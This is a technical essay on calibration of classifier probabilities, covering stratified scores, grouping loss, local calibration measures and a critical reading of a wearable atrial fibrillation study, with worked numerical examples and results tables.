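Forecasters encountered this problem long before neural network researchers did. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that predicts the average daily sales of thousands of items. A manager looks at the items that sold nothing yesterday and finds that the forecast was too high for all of them. This is unavoidable, since no forecast can be below zero. Items with exceptionally high sales will usually look under-forecast, because high sales are partly luck.

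Tichy calls "What was the forecast, given this outcome?" a backward-looking question. The answer depends on the whole assortment as well as the forecast's quality. Ten luxury cars sold in a day is probably far more than a small dealer expected, while ten bottles of orange juice is probably far less than a supermarket expected. The forward-looking question is what happened when the forecast had a given value. Tichy recommends this test, which a calibrated forecast has to pass. For a classifier, sorting patients by true class corresponds to the backward-looking question, and sorting them by predicted probability corresponds to the forward-looking one.

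*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that grouping forecasts by outcome can badly mislead. In its simulation, a perfect forecaster knows the average around which each observation varies, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each perfect forecast. Over all 10,000 observations, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal occurs when full probability distributions are scored with the log loss. The perfect forecaster's loss is 1.22 against the extremist's 5.90 on all the data, but 2.30 against 1.88 on the highest observations.

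They trace this to two ways of splitting the relation between forecasts and outcomes, which Murphy and Winkler described in 1987. The distribution of outcomes for each forecast measures calibration, while the distribution of forecasts for each outcome measures discrimination. A forecast can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated, so results grouped by outcome cannot show whether it is calibrated. Lerch and colleagues advise against any grouping by outcome. They also found that the extremist's advantage disappears when the observations are highly predictable, so the distortion is worst where prediction is hard, as it often is in medicine.

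### Scoring each true class separately

Proper scoring rules protect against dishonest probabilities only when both outcomes are included. Computing the log loss or Brier score separately for each class, as Bench and colleagues do with the log loss, removes this protection. For an ill patient, the halved Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ and the log loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the stated probability of disease. Both keep falling until $p=1$, whatever the patient's symptoms, so a model that calls everyone certainly ill gets the best possible score among ill patients.

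The class-stratified Brier score averages the squared error separately for positive and negative cases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* credits it to work by Wallace and Dahabreh from 2012 and 2014. If a model's probabilities for a rare positive class are too low, raising them improves the score for the positive cases, but so does raising probabilities that are already right.

In this cohort, a developer who chose a calibrator by the stratified score would pick the one in the fourth row of the table, which replaces the correct probabilities of disease, 0.05 and 0.75, with 0.183 and 0.927.

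| Halved Brier score | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Mean of the two classes | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.239 | 0.037 | 0.138 | 0.076 |
| Exaggerated (0.183 and 0.927) | 0.145 | 0.085 | 0.115 | 0.096 |
| "Certainly ill" for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.810 |

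Among the first four rows, the exact probabilities have the best ordinary Brier score (last column) and the exaggerated ones have the worst. The order is reversed for the score among ill patients and for the mean of the two classes. Log loss has the same problem when it is computed only on ill patients. It rises from 0.548 for the uncalibrated model to 0.858 after isotonic regression, although the log loss over all patients falls.

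The exaggerated values come from a general result that Lerch and colleagues cite. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying the true probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to one. Averaging the two classes equally amounts to weighting ill patients by $1/0.19$ and healthy ones by $1/0.81$. For patients with a positive prediction, who are ill 75% of the time, the best statement under these weights is

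$$\frac{0.75/0.19}{0.75/0.19 + 0.25/0.81} = 0.927 .$$

This probability would be correct if half of all patients were ill. In the actual cohort it is far too high, and a doctor who treats patients with a probability above 0.8 would wrongly treat all 200.

*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) found the same effect in experiments on imbalanced data. Methods that rebalance the classes before training had a significantly lower Brier score for the rare class, and the paper's own method, which adjusts the decision threshold instead, had a significantly lower one for the common class. The paper notes that the rare-class score would be zero if every probability were 1, and advises caution with stratified scores. This defect comes from the stratification and not, as the paper says, from the Brier score, since the stratified log loss also has it and the ordinary Brier score does not.

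Lerch and colleagues describe proper scores that emphasise chosen outcomes without rewarding exaggerated forecasts. One of them, the censored likelihood score, uses the detailed forecast within the region of interest and only the total probability outside it. With two classes, and the positive class as the region of interest, the score is $-\ln p$ for a positive case and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a negative one. This is the ordinary log loss over all patients, the same score that the developer started with.

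The stratified score is instead useful for comparing a model across hospitals with different shares of ill patients. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* proves that its two parts do not depend on how common each class is, as long as the model's outputs within each class keep the same distribution. In this respect they resemble sensitivity and specificity. Calibration, however, does depend on how common each class is. If the share of ill patients rose from 19% to half, 93% of the patients given a probability of 0.75 would be ill. The two parts of the stratified score would not change, so they cannot be measuring calibration.

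### What the true-class figures are good for

Looking at the true classes is still useful because pooled scores can overlook a rare class almost entirely. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rare events hardly affect the Brier score, so a naive system can get the better score when classes are imbalanced. If ten of 1,000 patients are ill, giving everyone a 1% probability yields a halved Brier score of 0.0099. Another model gives the ten ill patients a probability of 0.6, 90 healthy patients 0.35 and everyone else zero. It ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, but it scores 0.0126 and appears worse than the constant forecast.

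This is a fair objection to relying on a single pooled number, but splitting the Brier score into its components is a better remedy than scoring ill patients alone. The split shows that the second model has perfect discrimination, 0.0099, and a miscalibration of 0.0126, which a post-hoc calibrator could remove. The score among ill patients would mix the two.

Research on fairness offers a second reason. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that a fair risk score might satisfy for two groups, such as men and women. The score should be calibrated in each group, people who are truly positive should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are truly negative. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can satisfy all three only if prediction is perfect or the two groups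 have the same share of positives. Pleiss and colleagues credit them with the equation that relates the two average shortfalls.

For example, suppose a second hospital uses the cohort model's isotonic probabilities, 0.05 and 0.75, and they are exactly calibrated there too. Half of its 1,000 patients get a positive prediction, whereas only a fifth did in the first hospital. Its 400 ill patients receive an average disease probability of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the first hospital's 190 ill patients. A given probability corresponds to the same disease rate in both hospitals, and the averages differ only because the second hospital treats more high-risk patients.

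The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that defendants who did not reoffend had higher average scores if they were African-American than if they were white. Defenders of the tool answered that its scores were calibrated for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) favours calibration, arguing that unequal false positive rates are not evidence of unfairness because a calibrated tool must produce them whenever the groups' base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues stay neutral, calling calibration clearly crucial but adding that it may still be important to know when the other conditions fail.

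Someone who runs a screening programme wants to know how ill patients fare, and in the cohort they fare badly after isotonic regression. Of the 190 ill patients, 40 are told they have a 95% probability of being healthy. That probability is correct across all 800 people who receive it, but the 40 who are ill could die because of it.

For a calibrated model, it is possible to say exactly what a large shortfall means. Let $R$ be the discrimination component of the Brier score divided by the uncertainty component, so that $R$ is 0 for a constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one. If a share $\mu$ of the population is ill, the average shortfall is

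$$(1-\mu)(1-R)\ \text{ among ill patients}, \qquad \mu\,(1-R)\ \text{ among healthy patients.}$$

In the cohort, $R = 0.0784/0.1539 = 0.51$, which again gives 0.397 and 0.093. Any shortfall that remains after perfect calibration therefore depends on how rare the class is and how poorly the model discriminates. With the same $R$ and a disease affecting 1% of people, the shortfall would be 0.49 among ill patients and 0.005 among healthy ones.

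A developer who finds a large true-class gap should first check reliability by predicted class. If that is also poor, a different calibrator may help. If it is good, no function of the model's output can reduce the shortfall among ill patients without making some probabilities wrong. The 40 missed patients have the same score as 760 healthy ones, so any function of the score gives all 800 the same probability. Only further information that separates the two groups, such as another test or a better model, would help the missed patients.

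The advice in the *Good Practice Guide* is sound when users can identify the groups at the time of prediction. Harris and colleagues also suggest checking reliability at different levels of signal quality, though they mention it for numerical predictions such as blood pressure. A sensor can measure signal quality before anyone knows the diagnosis, so poor reliability at any level would be a fault in the model's probabilities.

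## Cases with the same score but different risks

Probabilities can remain poorly calibrated for a group of patients after post-hoc recalibration, even when doctors can identify that group before the diagnosis. With two classes, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors all compute the new probability from the old score alone, so patients with the same score get the same probability even if their risks differ. With more classes, the calibrators use all the logits, and cases with identical logits still get identical probabilities.

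### Two kinds of patient with one score

Suppose half of the cohort's 200 patients with a positive prediction have a symptom that the model ignores. Of the 100 with the symptom, 95 are ill, and of the 100 without it, 55 are ill, which gives the same total of 150 ill patients as before.

| | Stated probability | Gap with the symptom | Gap without it | Average of the two gaps | Gap for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
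| Uncalibrated | 0.881 | 0.069 | 0.331 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.910 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Venn-ABERS, merged | 0.748 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.002 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both bring the cohort's ECE to zero, but neither changes the average gap over the two subgroups. For any stated probability $p$ between 0.55 and 0.95, the gaps are $0.95-p$ and $p-0.55$, so their average is always 0.20.

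Among the patients with the symptom, isotonic regression almost tripled the gap. This is a real fault in the probabilities, unlike a true-class gap. But the original model was nearly right about these patients only by luck, because it was overconfident about positive predictions in general and these patients happened to have a higher risk than the rest.

The average gap also doesn't reflect the improvement from isotonic regression. The mean squared gap over the two subgroups is $(p-0.75)^2 + 0.04$, which is 0.057 for the uncalibrated model, 0.066 after temperature scaling and 0.040 after isotonic regression. A calibrator can remove the first term, but the 0.04 remains for any function of the score.

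The remaining 0.04 matters for treatment. Under the earlier rule, a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a missed case, so the best decision based on the score alone is to treat none of the 200 patients, which does 150 units of harm. Treating only those with the symptom would halve the harm to $5\times 4 + 55 = 75$ units.

### The grouping loss

The name for the loss from putting unlike cases under one score is the grouping loss. Write $S$ for the stated probability of the positive class, $Q$ for the true probability given everything known about the case, and $\bar Q$ for the average of $Q$ among cases with the same $S$. The halved Brier score then splits into three parts:

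$$E\bigl[(S-Y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{E\bigl[(S-\bar Q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(\bar Q-Q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[Q(1-Q)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

If all the patients with a negative prediction have the same 5% risk, the cohort's score before recalibration is 0.0828, made up of a calibration part of 0.0073, a grouping part of 0.0080 and a remainder of 0.0675. Temperature scaling lowers the calibration part to 0.0064, and isotonic regression lowers it to zero. Both methods leave the grouping part at 0.0080, which is larger than the original calibration part.

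Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, prove that recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss. Recalibration leaves the loss unchanged if it maps different scores to different probabilities, as temperature scaling does with two classes, but can increase it if it merges scores. For example, if isotonic regression puts equal numbers of cases with true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.7 on one step at 0.65, the grouping loss for those cases rises by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. This increase is the same quantity as the discrimination lost through ties.

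A score can lose information even when the model uses all the relevant inputs. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that treats two correlated measurements as independent. Correctly recalibrating its score accounts for the correlation, but the score has already combined the measurements badly and lost some information about each case.

Nobody can observe $Q$, because each case has only one outcome, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort the test cases into 15 confidence bins. Within each bin, a decision tree splits the cases into regions using the features that the network computes just before its final layer. They fit the tree on one half of the data and count correct predictions in each region on the other half. Then they subtract the spread that chance and bin width alone would produce. The result is only a lower bound because it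 leaves out differences within regions.

They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Isotonic regression, fitted on half of these images, removed nearly all of every network's calibration loss but barely changed the grouping loss. For one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, the calibration loss fell from 0.017 to 0.000, while the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.036 to 0.039. The square root of 0.039 is about 0.2, so the chance that a prediction was right typically differed from its calibrated confidence by at least as much as in the cohort's two subgroups.

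On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same estimate was close to zero for all the networks. A text classifier had an estimated grouping loss of 0.000 on topics it had trained on and 0.015 on new topics, both before and after isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues infer that grouping loss is greater on data unlike the training data. This is plausible, but the estimate is a lower bound, so a value of zero does not rule out grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models, counting each answer as right or wrong.

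### Neighbours in the features and neighbours in the probabilities

Local reliability is agreement among neighbouring cases. Neighbours can be cases with similar features inside the network (close in feature space) or cases with similar predictions (close on the probability simplex, the set of all possible lists of class probabilities). Measures that use the simplex, including the ECE and its class-by-class versions, cannot detect a grouping loss among cases with identical predictions, such as the cohort's 200 predicted positives.

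The local calibration error, or LCE, combines the two. Barbera and colleagues extend it from confidence to all classes. For class $k$,

$$\mathrm{LCE}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j\in B(i)} w_{ij}\,(p_{jk}-y_{jk})\Bigr| .$$

Here $B(i)$ contains the cases whose probability for class $k$ falls in the same bin as case $i$'s. The weights $w_{ij}$ sum to one and shrink with distance in feature space. Errors can cancel only between cases with similar scores and similar features.

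### Cases with few neighbours

A simpler measure uses only how crowded a case's surroundings are. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, define the proximity $D$ of a case from its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the feature space. Proximity is near 1 in dense regions and near 0 in sparse ones. They then condition the calibration error on both confidence $C$ and proximity:

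$$\mathrm{PIECE} = E\Bigl[\,\bigl|P(\hat Y = Y \mid C, D) - C\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

This error is provably never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only if errors in dense and sparse regions do not cancel.

To see whether such cancelling is common, they compared the accuracy of 504 ImageNet networks on images from the sparsest fifth of the data and on images from the densest fifth that had the same confidence. The difference was statistically significant for over 80% of the networks (72% after correcting for multiple tests). The networks were generally more overconfident about images in sparse regions, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the difference. Overfitting may be the reason, since accuracy on the training images exceeded accuracy on new images by 31.7 percentage points in sparse regions and by 0.6 points in dense ones.

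Their results for a text classifier that sorts Yahoo questions by topic show how far recalibration goes:

| Error in % | ECE | Conditioned on proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 4.56 | 4.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.50 | 2.22 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| Histogram binning | 3.28 | 5.33 |
| Temperature scaling, then a correction for proximity | 0.42 | 1.34 |

Temperature scaling removed 89% of the ECE but only 53% of the proximity-conditioned error. Histogram binning lowered the ECE but raised the proximity-conditioned error, both here and on a second text dataset. Some of the error that remains in the last column is probably sampling noise, because conditioning on proximity leaves fewer cases in each bin.

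A correction for proximity can separate two groups only if one is more isolated than the other. Barbera and colleagues construct two equally dense groups that have the same score of 0.6 but true frequencies of 0.55 and 0.65. A correction based on score and density still gives both groups 0.6. The cohort's two subgroups are the same size, so a correction for proximity might well leave their gaps of 0.20 unchanged.

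### How the calibrators do on a local measure

Barbera and colleagues compared calibrators on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, a set of medical images in eight classes. They fine-tuned residual networks, fitted the calibrators on separate data and repeated everything with five random seeds. They use "ECE" for a one-against-the-rest error, calculated for each class and averaged by class frequency. Kull and colleagues' Dirichlet calibration applies a linear transformation to the logarithms of all the class probabilities. Barbera and colleagues did not test Venn-ABERS predictors.

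Each cell gives the one-against-the-rest error followed by the LCE, both multiplied by 100:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 1.53 / 1.54 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 7.25 / 7.68 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.72 / 1.27 | 0.24 / 0.34 | 1.96 / 4.13 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.47 / 1.15 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 3.60 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.37 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 2.76 |
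| LoCal Nets | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 1.44 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression again reduced the global error by much more than the local error. On the medical images, isotonic regression removed 87% of the global error and 53% of the local error. The LCE rose in only one comparison, slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34 for temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figures are also odd in that the uncalibrated LCE is lower than the global error, probably because the LCE leaves out bins with fewer than 20 cases.

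LoCal Nets, proposed by Barbera and colleagues, can give different probabilities to two images with identical logits because it uses the network's features as well as its logits. A small extra network learns new logits and a new, shorter list of features from the calibration set. Training pulls each prediction towards the class frequencies among the case's neighbours, and pulls neighbours of the same class together. The method doesn't need to look up neighbours when it makes a prediction.

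Accuracy also rose, from 60.3% to 63.0% on the medical images and from 67.0% to 68.8% on CIFAR-100. LoCal Nets had the lowest log loss of all the methods on these two datasets. On CIFAR-10, Dirichlet calibration had a lower log loss than LoCal Nets (0.332 against 0.347) but a higher LCE.

### The choice of distance and bandwidth

Using such a measure requires choosing a distance and a bandwidth, which sets how quickly a neighbour's weight shrinks with distance. The cohort shows that this choice partly determines the result. For patients with a positive prediction after isotonic regression, the measured gap is $0.20\,(2w-1)$, where $w$ is the share of the weight that falls on a patient's own subgroup. The gap is 0.20 if all the weight falls on that subgroup, 0.10 if three quarters does, and zero if the two subgroups count equally.

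A narrow neighbourhood, by contrast, can contain too few cases to estimate the risk reliably. If ten patients all have a real risk of 0.75, and the model says 0.75, the share who turn out to be ill still differs from 0.75 by 0.11 on average. Barbera and colleagues derive a bound on the LCE that includes both effects, with one term that grows as the neighbours get further away and another that grows as the weight concentrates on fewer of them. The choice of distance also matters, because if the network's features carry no information about the symptom, the two subgroups are mixed in the feature space and no bandwidth can separate them.

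The objection applies most strongly to the LCE results for LoCal Nets, because Barbera and colleagues used the same bandwidth to train the method and to score it. A method trained to match one kind of neighbourhood should do well when tested on that kind. Log loss doesn't depend on a bandwidth, so the gains in log loss on CIFAR-100 and the medical images are better evidence than the LCE, though the result on CIFAR-10 is a reason for caution.

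But the ordinary ECE also depends on how cases are grouped. *Beyond Probability Partitions* (Yang, Zhan and Gan, 2023) expresses the ECE, its class-wise version and several other measures as a single formula that differs only in the grouping. If all cases form one group, always forecasting the class frequencies gets a perfect score. If each case is its own group and the measure uses a proper score, only the true probabilities get the best score. Finer groups lead to larger estimation errors. When Yang and colleagues learned the groups and a temperature for each group on the same data, the ECE on three CIFAR-10 networks was higher than with a single temperature. Learning the groups on separate data made it slightly lower.

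The lower bound of Perez-Lebel and colleagues deals with the objection best. Any split of the cases gives a valid bound if the analyst chooses the split on separate data and corrects for chance, so a poor choice misses real differences but does not tend to produce false ones. The LCE has no correction for chance, so its absolute size is hard to interpret, and it is more useful for comparing calibrators on the same cases.

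### One dataset under four conditions

Splitting the data by a known condition doesn't require a distance. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compares temperature scaling with isotonic regression for a two-class model under four conditions, labelled C1 to C4, within one dataset. The table shows the change in Brier score (negative is better) and the calibration slope, which comes from regressing the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the probabilities are too extreme.

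| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier change, temperature scaling | −0.0002 | −0.0030 | −0.0052 | −0.0074 |
| Brier change, isotonic regression | +0.0267 | +0.0558 | −0.0037 | +0.0405 |
| Slope, temperature scaling | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Slope, isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling helped a little under every condition, whereas isotonic regression helped only under C3, and by much less than it hurt elsewhere. The two methods did not differ significantly in discrimination. Virdee reports that an earlier analysis pooling the conditions hid this change of sign and made isotonic regression look harmless. The second claim doesn't fit the numbers. If the conditions were equally large, the pooled Brier score would have risen by 0.030, and C3 would need to hold about nine tenths of the cases for the changes to cancel. Pooling could, however,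 hide the small gain under C3.

The study is weak evidence about calibrators in general. Virdee does not identify the dataset or the four conditions, and gives no confidence intervals for the Brier changes or the slopes. The cause of the harm is also unclear. Isotonic regression cannot raise the Brier score on the cases used to fit it, so a rise of 0.056 means that the fitted steps did not generalize to the test cases. The calibration set could have been too small, or its cases could have differed from the test cases. Virdee mentions limited calibration data when explaining why the study left out Platt scaling.

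## Results on medical data

The heartbeat study by Bench and colleagues is the most direct comparison of temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors on patient data. Much of the concern that recalibration harms individual classes comes from this study. Its overall results favour the calibrators. Its results by true class appear worse after recalibration, but most of that apparent loss has other causes.

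### Data, networks and base models

Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke and often goes undiagnosed. A wrist sensor can detect it by shining light into the skin and recording the pulse. Bench and colleagues used 25-second recordings from the DeepBeat dataset, which covers 108 people with fibrillation and 67 without. The dataset's original split gave overoptimistic results, so they used a new one that keeps each person's recordings in a single subset and the share of fibrillation recordings nearly constant across subsets.

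| | Training | Monitoring the training | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments with fibrillation | 40,603 | 5,800 | 5,808 | 5,797 |
| People with fibrillation | 50 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Segments without | 65,646 | 9,456 | 9,273 | 9,580 |
| People without | 38 | 7 | 14 | 5 |

They trained two kinds of network on the raw signal, a large residual network and a smaller one modelled on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Each network produces a logit for each class and an estimate of how noisy that logit is. The predicted probability is an average over 100 random draws of the noisy logits.

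Each kind of network came in three versions. The first was a single trained network. The second used dropout, averaging the predictions of 50 passes with some units switched off at random in each. The third was a deep ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five networks trained from different random starting points.

Bench and colleagues applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to the dropout version and the ensemble, but not to the single network. They do not name the base model for the Venn-ABERS predictor. The predictor's AUC equals the single network's for both architectures (0.84 and 0.81), while the ensembles reach 0.86 and 0.83, so it was probably built on the single network. If so, the Venn-ABERS results reflect a weaker base model as well as a different calibrator.

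### The results

The table gives the results for the residual network on the test set. "None" means segments from people without fibrillation.

| | ECE | True-class ECE, none | True-class ECE, fibrillation | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, fibrillation | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 86% | 64% | 1.169 |
| Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 88% | 61% | 0.973 |
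| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 88% | 61% | 0.692 |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 95% | 46% | 0.682 |
| Venn-ABERS, merged | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 | 91% | 52% | 0.691 |

All three calibrators lowered the log loss substantially. Isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS also lowered the ECE, but temperature scaling did not change it. The reliability diagrams suggest that this is because the correction overshot on the test patients, turning overconfident models into underconfident ones.

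Results for the smaller network were similar. Its ensemble had an ECE of 0.076 before recalibration, 0.081 with temperature scaling, 0.062 with isotonic regression and 0.055 with Venn-ABERS. Isotonic regression on the smaller network with dropout gave the lowest ECE overall, 0.048.

The log losses seem too high for an AUC of 0.86. A constant forecast of 0.377, the share of test segments with fibrillation, would have a log loss of 0.663 in natural logarithms, which is lower than every value in the table. The study may have used base-2 logarithms, in which case the constant forecast would have a log loss of 0.956 and the recalibrated models would do clearly better. Comparisons between the rows are valid with either base.

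One measure, the uncertainty calibration error, got much worse after recalibration. It compares the error rate in a bin with half the entropy of the predictions, where entropy is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For the residual ensemble it rose from 0.054 to 0.149 with temperature scaling and to 0.129 with isotonic regression. Bench and colleagues attribute the increase to the measure itself, and a short calculation supports them. A prediction with confidence 0.9 has a halved entropy of 0.234. If it is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is 0.1, so the measure gives a calibration error of 0.134 when the true one is zero. At confidence 0.8 it gives 0.161. Values of 0.13 to 0.15 are therefore about what a well-calibrated model should get.

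### Reading the true-class figures

The true-class ECE has the same weakness, because even a calibrated model's confidence can differ from its accuracy within each true class. The reported accuracies allow a rough estimate of the expected difference.

After isotonic regression, the ensemble detected 46% of the 5,797 fibrillation segments and cleared 95% of the 9,580 others. It therefore predicted fibrillation about 3,150 times and was right 85% of the time. It predicted no fibrillation about 12,230 times and was right 74% of the time. Now imagine a model that makes exactly these predictions with a confidence of 0.85 for every positive one and 0.74 for every negative one. Its predicted-class reliability would be perfect. With a separate bin for each of the two confidence values, its true-class ECE would be

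$$0.95\times 0.26 + 0.05\times 0.85 \approx 0.29 \quad\text{without fibrillation},$$

$$0.46\times 0.15 + 0.54\times 0.74 \approx 0.47 \quad\text{with fibrillation}.$$

The reported figures, 0.182 and 0.264, are well below these. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because the real model has many confidence levels, and right and wrong predictions partly cancel when they share a bin. But errors of this size are not evidence that isotonic regression gave anyone a wrong probability.

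Before recalibration, the ensemble had the best true-class figure in the study, an error of 0.013 for people without fibrillation. However, its predictions of "no fibrillation" were probably overconfident. Its accuracy on people without fibrillation was 88%, so its average confidence for them must have been within 0.013 of 0.88. But only 79% of its "no fibrillation" predictions were right, because it also made this prediction for 39% of the fibrillation segments. People without fibrillation account for most of these predictions, so confidence that matches the ensemble's accuracy on them is probably too high for the whole group that receives the prediction.

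Temperature scaling changed no decisions, so accuracy stayed the same. It lowered confidence by roughly 0.1 in both classes, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy for the fibrillation segments (from 0.186 to 0.083) but widened it for the others (from 0.013 to 0.127). For a patient told "no fibrillation", the lower confidence was probably an improvement.

The class-specific log losses also fit poorly with the idea that recalibration helps the larger class at the expense of the smaller one. For fibrillation segments, the ensemble's log loss fell from 1.977 to 1.031 with temperature scaling and 1.012 with isotonic regression. For the other segments, the majority, it rose from 0.366 to 0.487 and 0.482. A log loss computed on one true class is not a proper score, so neither change is strong evidence about calibration. If the figures are accepted as evidence anyway, they indicate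 that the smaller class gained.

### Decisions that moved

Isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS often turned a score above 0.5 into a probability below 0.5. After isotonic regression, the ensemble missed about 870 more fibrillation segments and raised about 670 fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy fell from about 78% to 77%. Accuracy could not have fallen on the calibration set, because isotonic regression is optimal there at every threshold, so the drop reflects a difference between the people in the calibration and test sets.

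This harms patients with undetected fibrillation, but it comes from keeping the threshold at 0.5, not from a loss of information. At a threshold that keeps specificity above 80%, Bench and colleagues report nearly the same sensitivity for the ensemble (75%) and after isotonic regression (74%).

For the residual network with dropout, however, isotonic regression lowered the sensitivity at this specificity from 75% to 60%, although the AUC stayed at 0.85. Isotonic regression produces a step function, which offers only as many thresholds as it has steps. Probably none of them gave a specificity near 80%, which left only the next threshold up, with a higher specificity and more missed cases. The ECE does not measure this practical drawback of isotonic regression.

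### Five people without fibrillation

The test set has 15,377 segments from only 24 people, and all 9,580 segments without fibrillation come from five of them. Segments from the same person are far from independent because they share that person's skin, habits and heart.

If the five people contributed equally, each provided about 1,900 segments. The ensemble misclassified 12% of the segments without fibrillation, or about 1,150. One person with three in five segments misclassified could account for all of these errors. Differences of a few percentage points between calibrators in this class could likewise be due to one person's pulse.

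The test data may contain no examples of rare problems. If 45% of people without fibrillation had some harmless trait that confused the network, a random group of five would still include nobody with it one time in 20. Bench and colleagues used a bootstrap, which redraws the test data many times, to check which models were significantly better. The bootstrap accounts for this only if it redraws people rather than segments.

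Another limitation is that the temperature and the isotonic steps were fitted on a calibration set of 34 people. Temperature scaling may have overshot partly because these people differed from the test group.

### The authors' explanation

Bench and colleagues argue that the calibrators prioritise the whole population over individual classes, and they support this with the log loss. As expected, isotonic regression has the lowest log loss overall for both networks, but not within each class. They conclude that the methods favour the dominant class and that the field needs techniques that account for class imbalance.

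The study ranked the methods by the average of the two true-class ECEs. The uncalibrated ensemble came first with 0.100, and the temperature-scaled one came second with 0.105. Isotonic regression scored 0.223, although it had the lowest overall ECE and log loss. Even a perfect calibrator would have large true-class errors. A ranking by predicted class might look quite different, but the study did not check predicted-class reliability.

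The *Good Practice Guide* by Harris and colleagues came out of the same European project and cites this comparison as background. Its advice on judging reliability by class has the same weakness. The guide also notes that public datasets of pulse signals are often small, and that some may have inaccurate labels because they were annotated by software rather than experts. Any calibrator fitted to wrong labels reproduces their error rate.

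### Blood pressure in patients seen before and in new ones

A second task in the same study shows more clearly how new patients affect a calibrator's performance. Bench and colleagues trained networks to estimate surgical patients' blood pressure from ten-second pulse signals, using readings from a sensor inside an artery as the true values. The networks predict a blood pressure and a variance, so calibration here means that the typical error matches the predicted standard deviation.

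Their measure, the expected normalised calibration error, sorts the predictions by stated variance into 15 bins of equal size. If $\sigma_m$ is the square root of the mean predicted variance in bin $m$ and $e_m$ is the root mean squared error of the predictions there, then

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{m=1}^{15}\frac{|\sigma_m - e_m|}{\sigma_m}.$$

A bin with a predicted standard deviation of 10 mmHg and an actual error of 12 mmHg contributes 0.2 before averaging. For this task, temperature scaling multiplies all variances by the same factor.

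In the first of two experiments, the same 1,293 patients supplied the training, calibration and test data. In the second, these three sets had no patients in common, with 45 patients for calibration and 144 for testing. The table shows the ensembles' error for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure values.

| | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
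| Residual network, patients seen before | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Smaller network, patients seen before | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Residual network, new patients | 0.041 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Smaller network, new patients | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.104 |

With familiar patients, recalibration helped the residual network but had almost no effect on the smaller one, which was already well calibrated. The gains were larger for networks that predict blood pressure quantiles directly. In one of these, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.139 to 0.027.

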